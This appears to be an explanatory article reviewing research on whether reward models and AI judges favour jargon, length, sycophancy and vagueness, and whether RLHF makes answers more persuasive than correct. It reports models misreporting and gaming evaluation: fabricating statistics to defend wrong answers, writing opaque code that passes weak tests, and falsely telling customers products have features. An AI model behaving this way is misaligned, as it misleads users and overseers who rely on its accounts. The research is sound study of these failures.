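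## Do reward models and AI judges overvalue jargon?

A reward model or an AI judge usually stands in for human raters during training, so the effect on a model's prose depends on whether its preferences match people's. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested this with pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature. The reward models overvalued jargon relative to people, because they were roughly indifferent to jargon that people disliked.

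### Pairs that differ in one feature

The researchers studied length, structure (such as bulleted lists), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness, with 100 questions for each. For length, structure and jargon, they took single-sentence English questions from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare chat models. For vagueness, they used questions about research on language technology.

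GPT-4o wrote an answer to each question, rewrote it to add the feature, and then rewrote that version to remove the feature. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original, because a model that rewrites a text may also change other things, such as an awkward sentence. Side effects common to both rewrites should cancel out. The earlier example about exercise, in which weight control became "adipocyte lipolysis", shows the kind of jargon they studied.

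GPT-4o was told to change nothing else when it adjusted length, but not when it adjusted jargon, so the content may have changed along with the vocabulary. The jargon instructions were to use "advanced jargon" for a technically proficient audience in one version and simple language that a non-expert could easily understand in the other. Lay raters could also be expected to prefer the plain version, since it was written for readers like them.

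Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. For every feature except vagueness, the raters were online workers in the United States and Britain, who could declare a tie and had to explain their choice in writing. Explaining their choices may have made them more critical of jargon than ordinary raters, since Cruz and Lombrozo found that jargon lost much of its appeal once people tried to explain what they had read. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because those questions needed specialist knowledge. Their judgments are weaker evidence because they knew what the study was about.

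### Skew and miscalibration

The study uses two measures. Skew is the share of pairs in which a model or the human majority prefers the answer with the added feature. Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the model and the human majority disagree.

Suppose there are ten pairs, and the human majority prefers the jargon answer in pairs 1 and 6 only. Three invented models might compare with them as follows:

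| Who chooses | Pairs in which they choose jargon | Skew | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | 1, 6 | 20% | – |
| Model A | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 50% | 50% |
| Model B | 7, 8 | 20% | 40% |
| Model C | none | 0% | 20% |

Model A disagrees with people on pairs 2 to 6. Model B chooses jargon as often as people do but in different pairs, so it disagrees with them on 1, 6, 7 and 8. Model C never chooses jargon and disagrees only on 1 and 6, the two pairs where people chose it. A model can therefore choose jargon as often as people do without predicting when they would welcome a technical answer, and a model that always rejects jargon may agree with them more often.

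### What the reward models preferred

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models with between 2 and 27 billion parameters, all trained on the same Skywork preference data. The models' average miscalibration exceeded 50% for both jargon and vagueness, compared with about 15% for structure.

The reward models preferred the jargon answer in 47.5% of pairs, and people did in 20.9%. The human figure matches 19 of the 91 pairs left after excluding ties and three-way splits. With so few pairs, it could plausibly be between about 14% and 30%, but that range still indicates a clear dislike of jargon. The reward models' figure is too close to 50% to indicate a preference either way.

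In the worked example of selection, this would mean that $b$, the judge's taste for jargon, is close to zero for the reward models and negative for people. Training on the reward models' scores would not generally push a model towards jargon, but it also wouldn't push the model away from jargon, as the preferences of the human majority would. However, skew measures how often jargon raises the score, not by how much. A few large increases could outweigh many small decreases, so training could change how much jargon a model uses even if the split is nearly even.

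The reward models were also no good at predicting when people would accept jargon. If their choices had been completely unrelated to people's, the expected miscalibration would have been

$$0.475 \times 0.791 + 0.525 \times 0.209 \approx 0.485$$

The actual figure was slightly higher. A rule of always choosing the plain answer would have disagreed with people in only 20.9% of pairs.

The reward models did prefer vagueness, choosing the vaguer answer about 61% of the time. One question was about how researchers have studied the generation of clarifying questions. People preferred an answer that discussed particular kinds of language model, whereas the reward model preferred one that went through broad headings such as "Diverse Applications". That answer resembles a list, though, and in the tests of structure the reward models chose the more structured answer 89.5% of the time. A preference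 for lists may therefore explain some of their apparent preference for vagueness.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also calculated how strongly the features correlated with choices in these pairs. Averaged over all five features, the correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a strong reward model. The second average includes length and structure, which reward models clearly favor, so it doesn't measure how much they favor jargon.

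### What the AI judges preferred

The AI judges were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They were asked which answer was better but not whether the user could understand it, and their prompt included no description of the user.

These judges differed most from people on length and vagueness. They also chose the more sycophantic answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people did so about half the time. They were poor substitutes for human raters, but the study suggests that they encourage padding, vagueness and flattery more than jargon.

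There is some evidence that AI judges favour difficult text in general. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write answers about social values in several styles. The hard-to-read versions had an average US school grade level of 21.9, well beyond a university degree, compared with 10.8 for the easier versions. Complex words made up 39.9% of the harder text and 13.4% of the easier text. Four AI judges and two reward models tended to favour the harder text when given no information about the user, though the preference was statistically reliable only for some of them. The study did not collect people's preferences for comparison, and long words aren't necessarily jargon.

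The same study suggests that telling a judge which of the user's preferences are relevant would help. When the prompt included only those preferences, the best models chose the right answer more than 99% of the time. That figure is inflated because the researchers had kept only examples that GPT-4.1 could solve perfectly with this information. With a full profile, including about 200 statements of the user's values, accuracy stayed below 75%. A judge can evidently recognise plain text and choose it when asked, but is less reliable when it has to infer that the user would want it.

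### Why people's choices seem to conflict

In the reward models' training data, annotators chose the answer with jargon slightly more than half the time (54.4%), but in the controlled pairs the majority usually rejected it. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that jargon is easier to notice when it is the main difference between two answers. In the training data, the answer with jargon may have been better for other reasons.

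The majority vote makes people's dislike of jargon look more uniform than it was. The researchers report 77.3% agreement on jargon, counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3, which implies that only about a third of the pairs had a unanimous vote. If every dissenter chose the other answer rather than a tie, roughly 30% to 44% of individual votes went to the jargon answer.

If raters choose the answer with jargon one third of the time when two answers are otherwise equal, the Bradley–Terry formula implies that jargon lowers an answer's score by about 0.69 points. In the training data, however, answers with jargon had an advantage of 0.18 points. For the same raters to produce both results, those answers would have had to be about 0.87 points better in other ways, enough to win about 70% of comparisons if neither answer contained jargon. That difference in quality is substantial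 but not implausible, and it could be smaller if ordinary technical answers contain milder jargon than GPT-4o adds on request.

The two sets of choices may also reflect different raters and questions. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) looked for features that predicted people's choices in seven preference datasets, after controlling for length. In PRISM, a collection of conversations about values and controversial topics, a neutral and formal tone raised an answer's chance of being chosen by 9 percentage points. On Reddit, informal language or slang raised it by 7 points. Developers often mix such datasets, so a reward model can learn from contradictory signals.

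Movva and colleagues warn that these features may not have caused people's choices, but say a model can learn them anyway. A reward model could therefore learn to reward technical terms that merely accompany better content. Ordinary pairs do little to discourage this, because few include a jargon-filled answer that is no better than the other. Training can amplify even a small bias, but reliably measuring one as small as 54.4% would take many more than 100 pairs.

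### Retraining on counterexamples

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to supply the missing pairs. They selected pairs from the original training data in which neither answer contained jargon, then had GPT-4o add jargon to the losing answer and kept the other answer as the winner. They trained the reward models further on 750 of these counterexamples mixed with 250 ordinary pairs. They did much the same for the other features.

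Averaged over the five features, miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the difference between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 percentage points to 10.0. The effects varied widely:

| Feature | Change in skew (points) | Change in miscalibration (points) | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
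| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Miscalibration fell reliably only for jargon and vagueness. The reward models' scores on RewardBench, a general test of how well they identify better answers, hardly changed. The researchers also trained models on counterexamples for length, jargon and vagueness together, which helped with all three but lowered RewardBench scores by about 0.9%.

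After the correction for jargon alone, the models chose the jargon answer in about 22% of pairs, almost exactly as often as people did. But they still disagreed with people in at least a third of pairs, about as often as they would if their choices were unrelated to people's. So, like Model B in the invented example, the corrected models apparently could not tell when people would welcome technical language.

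This is probably because the jargon answer loses in every counterexample, so the model learns to penalise jargon but not to recognise when a term is useful. This could harm specialists. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes a similar problem with length. Two earlier corrections made reward models depend less on length, but they also reduced overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on questions where annotators preferred the longer answer. More broadly, the paper warns that correcting one bias can redirect a model's training towards another.

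GPT-4o added the jargon in both the counterexamples and the test pairs, so the reward models may have learned to recognise GPT-4o's way of adding jargon. The correction might work less well on jargon that arises naturally. The researchers did not train a chat model against the corrected reward models, so the study doesn't show whether doing so would make the chat model's answers plainer.

### Newer reward models

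The models in this study date from 2024 and 2025. Newer versions are much less influenced by style, at least in some tests. RM-Bench, a test of reward models, includes a hard set in which the worse answer has the more elaborate style. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports that two of the reward models Bharadwaj and colleagues tested scored 49.3% and 42.1% on this set, no better than guessing. A newer Skywork model with 8 billion parameters, the same size as the first, scored 86.5%, and a version trained on 40 million preference pairs scored 93.5%. Small models in the new series scored lower, down to 54.8% for the smallest. However, RM-Bench varies length and formatting, not jargon.

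A high-scoring reward model can still have strange preferences. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) searched for flaws in the new 8-billion-parameter Skywork model. One language model proposed features that might raise the scores Skywork gives, others edited answers to add or remove those features, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged which version was better. The paper counted a feature as a bias if Skywork scored answers higher with it but Claude did not prefer them.

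The search produced 17 candidates, and 10 held up in a final test. One candidate was using technical terms from psychology in answers about the model's own consciousness. Another was adding short explanations of technical terms in brackets, which should make jargon easier to understand. The candidates therefore don't suggest a simple preference for obscure writing.

The clearest result was for false authority. When users asked about events that had never happened, adding plausible invented details raised the reward by an average of 2.52 points. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the predicted chance that people would prefer the answer with those details is then about 93%. Claude chose it only 15.6% of the time. Invented details can make an answer seem well informed even when it contains no difficult words.

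He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, examined 50 pairs of answers scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B and listed six features that it might be rewarding without good reason. One resembles decorative jargon. They call it "polished prestige style", meaning formal or technical wording that makes similar content seem more expert. Their example changes "You can expect around 70% accuracy" to "You may anticipate an accuracy level of approximately 70%". The second version is stiff but easy to understand, and they don't report how much the change raised the score. They also found that the reward model favours direct answers with little embellishment.

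He and colleagues then retrained three reward models on counterexamples and, as a control, on the same amount of ordinary preference data. These were their scores on RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to superficial features, with the results for its style category shown separately:

| Reward model | Measure | Before | Ordinary data | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral-7B | Overall | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
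| | Style | 72.0 | 75.7 | 75.1 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | Overall | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| | Style | 74.6 | 79.8 | 78.8 |
| Skywork-V2 1.7B | Overall | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |
| | Style | 80.3 | 79.8 | 79.8 |

The counterexamples helped overall, but they were no better than ordinary data at reducing sensitivity to style. The newer Skywork model gained little from either. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not report a similar control, so this result makes the large improvement on jargon in their earlier study harder to interpret.

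Style may be especially hard to correct because it is so closely tied to content. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five high-quality reward models and found that biases towards length, sycophancy and overconfidence persisted. They also found a new bias towards the phrasing of particular language models. They argue that a simple correction applied the same way to every prompt can't remove this bias, because its sources vary from prompt to prompt.

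Reward models also differ in the styles they reward. In *reward-lens* (2026), a Skywork model penalised confident wording and formatting, while another reward model, ArmoRM, rewarded both. Jargon barely changed the scores of the four reward models in the main jargon experiment, but all four were trained on Skywork data, so this result may not hold for models trained on other data.

### Newer AI judges

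AI judges have improved in some respects. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, gave the same tests to two judges from 2024 and five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. In each test, they changed something that should not affect the verdict and counted how many verdicts changed, subtracting the number that changed when they repeated the original prompt. Swapping the order of the answers changed 37 and 21 of every 100 verdicts for the two older judges, but no more than 6 for any newer judge. All five newer judges marked down padding, which GPT-3.5 Turbo had rewarded.

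For several hundred maths and science questions in the experiment, GPT-4-Turbo had written two answers that were meant to be equally correct and complete, but one was less clear and coherent. Before the researchers altered anything, the 2026 judges chose the clearer answer between 94% and 98% of the time. This supports the sceptical view, at least for AI judges and obvious differences in clarity. But the result may not apply to fluent answers full of unfamiliar terms, which a language model can follow easily.

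The newer judges were no less sensitive to emotional tone or citations. Across the tests of padding and tone, Claude Sonnet 5.5's accuracy fell from 97% to 84% and GPT-6.1 Sol's from 94% to 77%. Invented citations often counted against an answer, even when it was the better one. Signs of scholarship can therefore hurt an answer's chances as well as help them, though some of the citations were implausible, so penalizing them may have been reasonable. Lukassen and colleagues did not test jargon, and they caution that their results may not apply when a judge must decide whether an explanation would help a lay reader.

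Other studies also find that more capable judges can still have stylistic biases. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the new 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model remained highly susceptible to several of the 12 biases tested. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), four of five AI judges strongly preferred answers with headings, lists and other formatting, even when the content was identical. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, compared with an average of 57% for two human annotators.

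Developers can reduce some biases without retraining the judge. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that judges were more consistent when they reasoned before answering. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), judges matched or outperformed specially trained bias detectors when researchers warned them about biases or had them correct their own verdicts. That paper's new tests cover authority, confidence and formatting, but they use factual questions with clear answers. A warning about jargon would also have to tell the judge what the reader knows.

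## Does optimising for approval make answers more convincing than they are good?

Training can amplify a slight preference among judges, and the amount depends on how heavily developers penalise drift from the starting model. In the simplest case, a formula gives the amount.

Suppose a model answers one question many times. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ be the starting model's probability of giving answer $y$, $r(y)$ the answer's score and $\beta$ the strength of the drift penalty. Training looks for the new probabilities $\pi$ that maximise

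$$E_{\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term is the average score. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and it is zero only if nothing has changed. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives the best possible solution:

$$\pi^{*}(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Training multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, then divides by $Z$ so that the probabilities add up to 1. This follows from rewriting the quantity to maximise as $\beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{*})$. Since $Z$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, this quantity is largest when the divergence is zero, which happens when $\pi$ equals $\pi^{*}$.

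When two answers have the same starting probability, only the gap between their scores matters. The 54.4% preference for jargon in the reward models' training data corresponds to a gap of about 0.18. With β = 0.1, that gap multiplies the odds of a jargon answer by about 5.8. All else being equal, a model that used jargon in 20% of its answers (odds of 0.25) would end up using it in about 59% (odds of about 1.46).

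The outcome is very sensitive to β, and training amplifies a dislike of jargon in the same way. The last column supposes that judges choose the jargon answer only a third of the time:

| Drift penalty (β) | Final share of jargon answers if judges choose them 54.4% of the time | If judges choose them a third of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 38% | 0.8% |
| 0.1 | 59% | 0.02% |
| 0.05 | 89% | practically none |

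### What the calculation leaves out

"All else equal" is a strong assumption. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what happens without it. Their subject is sycophancy, but the mathematics applies to any trait that an answer either has or lacks. For jargon, it gives

$$\text{change in share} = \frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_J - m_P)}{Z}$$

Here $p$ is the share of jargon answers before training, and $m_J$ and $m_P$ are the average values of $e^{r/\beta}$ among the answers with and without jargon.

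The formula applies to one question at a time, so the 20% in the example must mean that the model uses jargon in a fifth of its answers to the same question. Training can only favour jargon answers over plain ones if the model sometimes writes both for the same question. If it always used jargon on a fifth of questions and never on the others, $p(1-p)$ would be zero for every question and training would change nothing.

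The spread of the scores also matters, because $e^{r/\beta}$ grows so steeply that the highest-scoring answers account for most of the average. Suppose the scores of both kinds of answer follow bell curves, and the jargon answers still score 0.18 points higher on average. If the plain answers vary slightly more (a standard deviation of 0.35 against 0.30), the share of jargon rises only from 20% to about 22%, because the best plain answers outscore the best jargon answers. If the jargon answers vary more by the same amount, their share rises to about 88%. These spreads are invented, but the example shows that a judge's average preference can be a poor predictor of how training changes the answers.

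The calculation also assumes that training reaches the optimum, that jargon alone explains the 54.4%, and that the reward model learns this preference accurately. Developers usually stop training before the optimum, and the other two assumptions are doubtful. The 59% therefore shows only that a slight preference could change a model's style.

### Wrong answers that evaluators accepted

Wen and colleagues ran the most direct experiment on whether approval can rise without answers becoming more correct. They used tasks with known answers so they could check evaluators' judgements against them.

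In the question-answering task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students who had used Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on test inputs of their own. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether the model had been trained with RLHF.

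The researchers trained two seven-billion-parameter models. For question answering, they tried a general reward model based on comparisons from Chatbot Arena and a task-specific one based on people's evaluations of similar arguments. For programming, they had too few human evaluations to train a reward model. People in a pilot had checked programs with only a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests in a set that averaged 34 tests.

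| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, evaluators judging the trained model's answers did worse than chance.

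The table also shows that most or all of the extra approval came from wrong answers. Evaluators make an error when they accept a wrong answer or reject a right one. If correctness stays the same, the rise in approval plus the rise in errors equals twice the increase in accepted wrong answers, because the changes in accepted and rejected right answers cancel out. Half of that sum is 8.4 points for the general reward, so wrong answers account for most of the 9.4-point rise in approval. For programming, they account for all of the rise. With the task-specific reward, accepted wrong answers rose by 10.8 points while accepted right answers fell by 4.8.

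The evaluators used the full three minutes on questions both before and after the model was trained, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they were not simply taking less care. The increase in their error rates is less certain for programming, where only ten people took part and the result was barely significant (p = 0.049).

### How the wrong answers persuaded people

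The question-answering model won approval by making its wrong answers more persuasive, not harder to follow. Before training, it sometimes began by defending one answer and ended up defending the other, which evaluators noticed. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, their logical mistakes were subtler, and it fabricated more convincing evidence. One evaluator accepted an argument about open-access publishing because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct", although the model had made up the statistics.

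This partly contradicts the rater explanation. The evaluators were misled about content they did not have time to check, as that explanation predicts, but the prose was coherent. Clear writing can evidently also hide a mistake if checking the facts takes longer than reading the argument.

The programs, by contrast, became more opaque after training. Incorrect programs had fewer helper functions (small named pieces that divide the work into steps) and more complicated nested loops and conditions. Evaluators who could not follow the logic ran tests instead, and the programs tended to pass them. In one case, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests but every test the evaluator wrote. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, and its clear structure made the error easy to find.

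No person or reward model judged the programs during training. The reward depended only on the two simple tests, so the code could become unreadable without any judge preferring unreadable code. The programs therefore don't prove that approval rewards opacity, and they fit the no-reader explanation at least as well as the rater explanation. However, the opacity then helped wrong programs get past people, which is the effect opacity has under the rater explanation. A developer who collected those people's verdicts and trained on them would reward opaque code.

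The question-answering task may also have encouraged bluffing more than most tasks would. The paper's summary of the training data lists the question and the two options as the model's input, but not the passage. A model that had not seen the passage could hardly support its answer without inventing evidence. However, the paper also describes arguments that cite selected fragments of the passage, so it isn't clear how much of the text the model saw.

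### The same training with a better reward

Wen and colleagues repeated the training, this time rewarding the question-answering model only for choosing the right answer and the programming model only for passing every test. Evaluators then judged the results on 160 of the original 250 questions.

Correctness rose this time, while approval rose only slightly or fell. Evaluators accepted wrong answers more often, but the increase was much smaller than with the imperfect rewards. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't have to make models misleading, and the harm in the main experiment came largely from what the researchers rewarded.

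The better reward did not produce better explanations, though. Nothing in it depended on the argument, so the question-answering model's arguments were generally unconvincing and evaluators often chose "unsure". Kirchner and colleagues found something similar when they rewarded only correct answers to maths problems. On programming, however, evaluators became more confident and their confidence matched the truth more closely. Rewarding correctness can protect readers from persuasive mistakes but still leave them unable to tell why an answer is right.

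Nobody appears to have repeated this experiment with a frontier model. The original models were small even in 2024. A stronger model would get more of these questions right and have fewer mistakes to defend, but on harder questions it might defend its mistakes more convincingly. Redwood Research's complaint that Claude models oversell their work is consistent with the result, but it doesn't come from a controlled comparison. Shapira and colleagues offer newer evidence on the mechanism. In their computational experiments, reward models often scored agreeing with a user's false belief above correcting it, and optimising for those scores shifted behaviour in every configuration they tried.

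### A shopping assistant before and after RLHF

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a somewhat newer model, Llama 3 8B, along with Llama 2 7B. The title uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech made without regard for the truth. In the main test, a simulated shop, an assistant has information about three products, while the customer sees only the prices and asks for a particular feature. RLHF trained the assistant to satisfy the customer in the short term.

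The researchers varied what the assistant knew about the cheapest product. The table gives the share of cases in which Llama 3 claimed that this product had the feature:

| What the assistant knew | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Customers' satisfaction rose sharply, and more than 80% of the trained model's responses received the top rating. False reassurance became most common when the assistant had no information. Cruz and Lombrozo's readers similarly rewarded jargon when an explanation had a gap, although this assistant filled the gap with a false claim in plain language.

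To check whether the model had merely become confused, Liang and colleagues asked it directly whether it believed the product had the feature. They call the following measure the Bullshit Index:

$$\text{BI} = 1 - |\,\text{correlation between belief and claim}\,|$$

The index is near 0 when the model's claims closely follow its beliefs or consistently reverse them, as a liar's would, and near 1 when its claims have little to do with its beliefs. It rose by 0.285 after RLHF, mainly because the model stopped reporting what it believed, not because its beliefs got worse. The index treats the probability of a single word as the model's belief, which may not capture everything the model represents about a product.

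The researchers also counted four kinds of misleading language. Empty rhetoric, the closest of the four to decorative prose, is fluent or flowery language without substance. It increased by 39.8% in the shop. Weasel words, vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement, increased by 26.8%. Paltering, which means misleading with selected truths, increased by 57.8%, and unverified claims increased by 55.6%. In a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, with assistants in roles such as car seller and financial adviser, each kind increased by roughly 8% to 10%.

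One customer wanted a television with an OLED screen. Before RLHF, the assistant replied that it had no information about the screen type of two of the televisions. After RLHF, it replied that these two "could potentially deliver superior picture quality with deeper blacks". This sales talk doesn't answer the customer's question, but it contains no jargon and anyone can understand it.

The counts are weaker evidence than the false claims about products, because a language model, o3-mini, decided which responses contained each kind of language. When ten people judged each of 30 responses, they hardly agreed. Their agreement was 0.18 for empty rhetoric and 0.03 for weasel words, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. o3-mini matched the human majority on empty rhetoric 70% of the time. In a follow-up, 96% of people agreed with its verdicts on empty rhetoric, but they had read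 its reasoning first, which Liang and colleagues acknowledge probably influenced them.

The count of weasel words also can't separate evasion from appropriate caution, because the judge's instructions list "might" and "could" as signs of evasion, and an honest assistant uses these words when it is unsure. The increase is still some evidence that approval training makes answers vaguer.

Empty rhetoric had no clear effect on how well customers chose, before or after training. Paltering did the most damage, and its estimated harm nearly doubled after training. Asking several existing models to reason before they answered also increased empty rhetoric, so approval training is not its only source.

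### Length as the easiest route to a higher score

Length is the clearest example of a superficial feature that preference training amplifies. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained seven-billion-parameter Llama models on three preference datasets, then compared answers of similar length from before and after training to see how much the score had risen for reasons other than length. They also trained models without preference data, using a reward based only on how close an answer came to a target length.

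| Dataset | Average length (tokens) | Share of the score gain not due to length | Wins against the starting model, learned reward | Wins, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered from the web | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Technical questions | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| Conversation | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

Rewarding length alone worked about as well as rewarding the learned preferences. Simulated annotators built from language models chose the winners, and they may favour long answers, but that can't fully explain the result. On the web questions, picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% of comparisons, even though those answers were longer than the ones from length-only training. Training for length seems to have also made the answers more descriptive.

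The reward models gave length more weight than people did. In all three datasets, people preferred longer answers only slightly more often than shorter ones, yet on the web questions the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often, the correlation disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy at predicting people's preferences fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, little better than guessing.

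A preference for jargon could grow in the same way, first in the reward model and then in the model it trains. But the result also suggests why it might not. Training raises the score in whatever way is easiest, so a feature with a small effect may hardly change while a stronger one is available. Length penalties block the easiest way, which is to write longer answers, and this could make other features more important.

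### Favourite words

The best-known verbal habit of language models is overusing words such as "delve" and "intricate". Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, asked whether human feedback was responsible. They had two versions of a small Llama 3.2 model, one from before instruction tuning and preference training and one from after, continue the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020. The later version used "nuanced" more than 80 times as often as the earlier one, and "underscore" about 29 times as often. It used 814 words significantly more often than the earlier version did, and it used 813 of those more often than the human authors did.

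To find out whether people like these words, the researchers generated many abstracts from the same notes and selected 30 pairs of similar length, in which one abstract had many of the overused words and the other had few. They recruited 400 people from Africa, Southeast Asia and elsewhere in the Global South, where developers often hire annotators. The researchers excluded nearly half the ratings for inattention and other reasons. In the remaining ratings, people chose the version with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time.

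Juzek and Ward call this a systematic preference, but their statistics leave room for doubt. Their simplest test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, although each person rated up to 20 pairs. A second analysis allows for differences between people and between texts, but its tiny p-value comes from testing whether the preference exceeds 0%, when the relevant comparison is 50%. The reported figures imply a range of about 49% to 55%, which includes 50%, or no preference.

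Even if the preference is real, it does not easily explain the increase. With β = 0.1, a 52.4% preference would multiply the odds of a favoured text by only about 2.6. An 80-fold increase would require a β of about 0.02. And when the word-heavy version contained "nuanced", people chose it only 46.6% of the time, so a preference like theirs should have made that word rarer. Perhaps readers have tired of it since annotators rated the data that trained Llama. The model may also have picked up the habit from the example answers it learned to imitate. Juzek and Ward consider human feedback the most plausible cause, but their two models differ in several training steps.

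Most of these words aren't jargon. Readers know what "underscore" means, though they may find it tiresome. Some rarer technical terms on the list, such as "interoceptive", probably reflect the subjects of a few abstracts, which is how the researchers explain "radar".

### Dense grammar

A change in grammar is more likely to affect how hard a text is to read. *Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Markey and colleagues, 2024) compares how models and human authors continue the same texts. The researchers gave models about 500 words from each of thousands of human texts, including academic articles, news, fiction and television scripts, and asked for 500 more in the same style.

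GPT-4o used nominalisations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development" and "robustness") 2.1 times as often as people. It used present participial clauses, such as "leaning on his agility", 5.3 times as often. Linguists associate both features with dense, informational prose. The instruction-tuned Llama 3 models showed the same tendency, but the base versions stayed close to human rates. Larger models did not write more like people than smaller ones from the same family.

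This adds to the evidence that a dense style enters after pretraining. The style isn't simply academic, so a model that writes this way about tax law isn't necessarily imitating tax lawyers. Academic writing often uses passives that leave out who did something, but GPT-4o used them only about half as often as people did. It also used literary words in unlikely places, with "tapestry" appearing in 23% of its texts, across all the genres.

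More recent studies broadly agree. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that essays written by language models contained 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives than people's essays, and about half as many pronouns. Even when asked for minimal edits, the models made people's essays less personal. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) reports that models' scientific writing has more complex sentences and denser vocabulary than people's. But the features it measured explained only 5.6% of the variation between human and model text. Human authors also used more compounds, so the models' writing wasn't denser in every respect.

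This evidence doesn't show which training step is responsible. Reinhart and colleagues could only compare Llama before and after all of its later training, which combined imitation of example answers with preference training. Clark and colleagues' comparison of Olmo models has the same limitation. Reinhart and colleagues suggest that differences between the GPT and Llama styles could come from raters' preferences or from the tasks the developers chose.

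### Whether approval has rewarded jargon

The experiments with people and customers show that approval can rise while answers stay wrong or become less honest. The comparisons of style show that models write more densely after their later training. No experiment here tested whether models write densely because density wins approval. None rewarded a model for seeming expert and then measured both its jargon and its readers' comprehension.

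The evidence on persuasion suggests that models have easier ways to win approval than jargon. Wen and colleagues' model won it with consistent arguments and made-up evidence, and Liang and colleagues' assistant with reassurance, all of which a reader could follow. Training would favour jargon only if it raised the scores of answers that were already long, confident and fluent, or worked where those qualities did not. Judging by Cruz and Lombrozo's results, jargon is most likely to do this in explanations with an obvious gap, but the models in these experiments filled the gap in other ways.

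## What happened to the prose of leading models in 2026

In the summer of 2026, users complained that Anthropic's newest Claude models were hard to understand. By the end of September, Anthropic had released other models that it said wrote more clearly. Companies change many things between releases and publish few of them, so the cause is harder to isolate than in an experiment. But these are large models that people use, whereas researchers have mostly run their training experiments on small ones. Each view of opacity has to account for both the hard prose and the later improvement.

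### From Fable 5 to Fable 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9. In a blog post four days later, the developer desty placed it a tier above Anthropic's Opus models and called its official prompting guide strange. Most of the guide's advice was about making the model do less, stop, or rewrite its output so that a person could follow it, and almost none was about getting it to do more. Anthropic therefore knew almost from the start that the model's output could be hard to understand.

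Anthropic had to withdraw the model from June 12 to July 1, but complaints accumulated over the rest of the summer. Many came from programmers who ran into labels that Claude had invented and never explained, like the "load-bearing pinned gate". One forum user, who had paid $200 a month for Claude, tried having it write in Simplified Technical English, a standard for aircraft manuals that restricts vocabulary and grammar. This helped a little, but the user still found the answers too wordy and much preferred GPT-5.6 Sol. Another complained that Claude used ordinary words in odd senses, such as "address" for a place and "grammar" for a structure. These threads don't show how many users had the problem, or whether roon was right that some of them had simply tired of the style.

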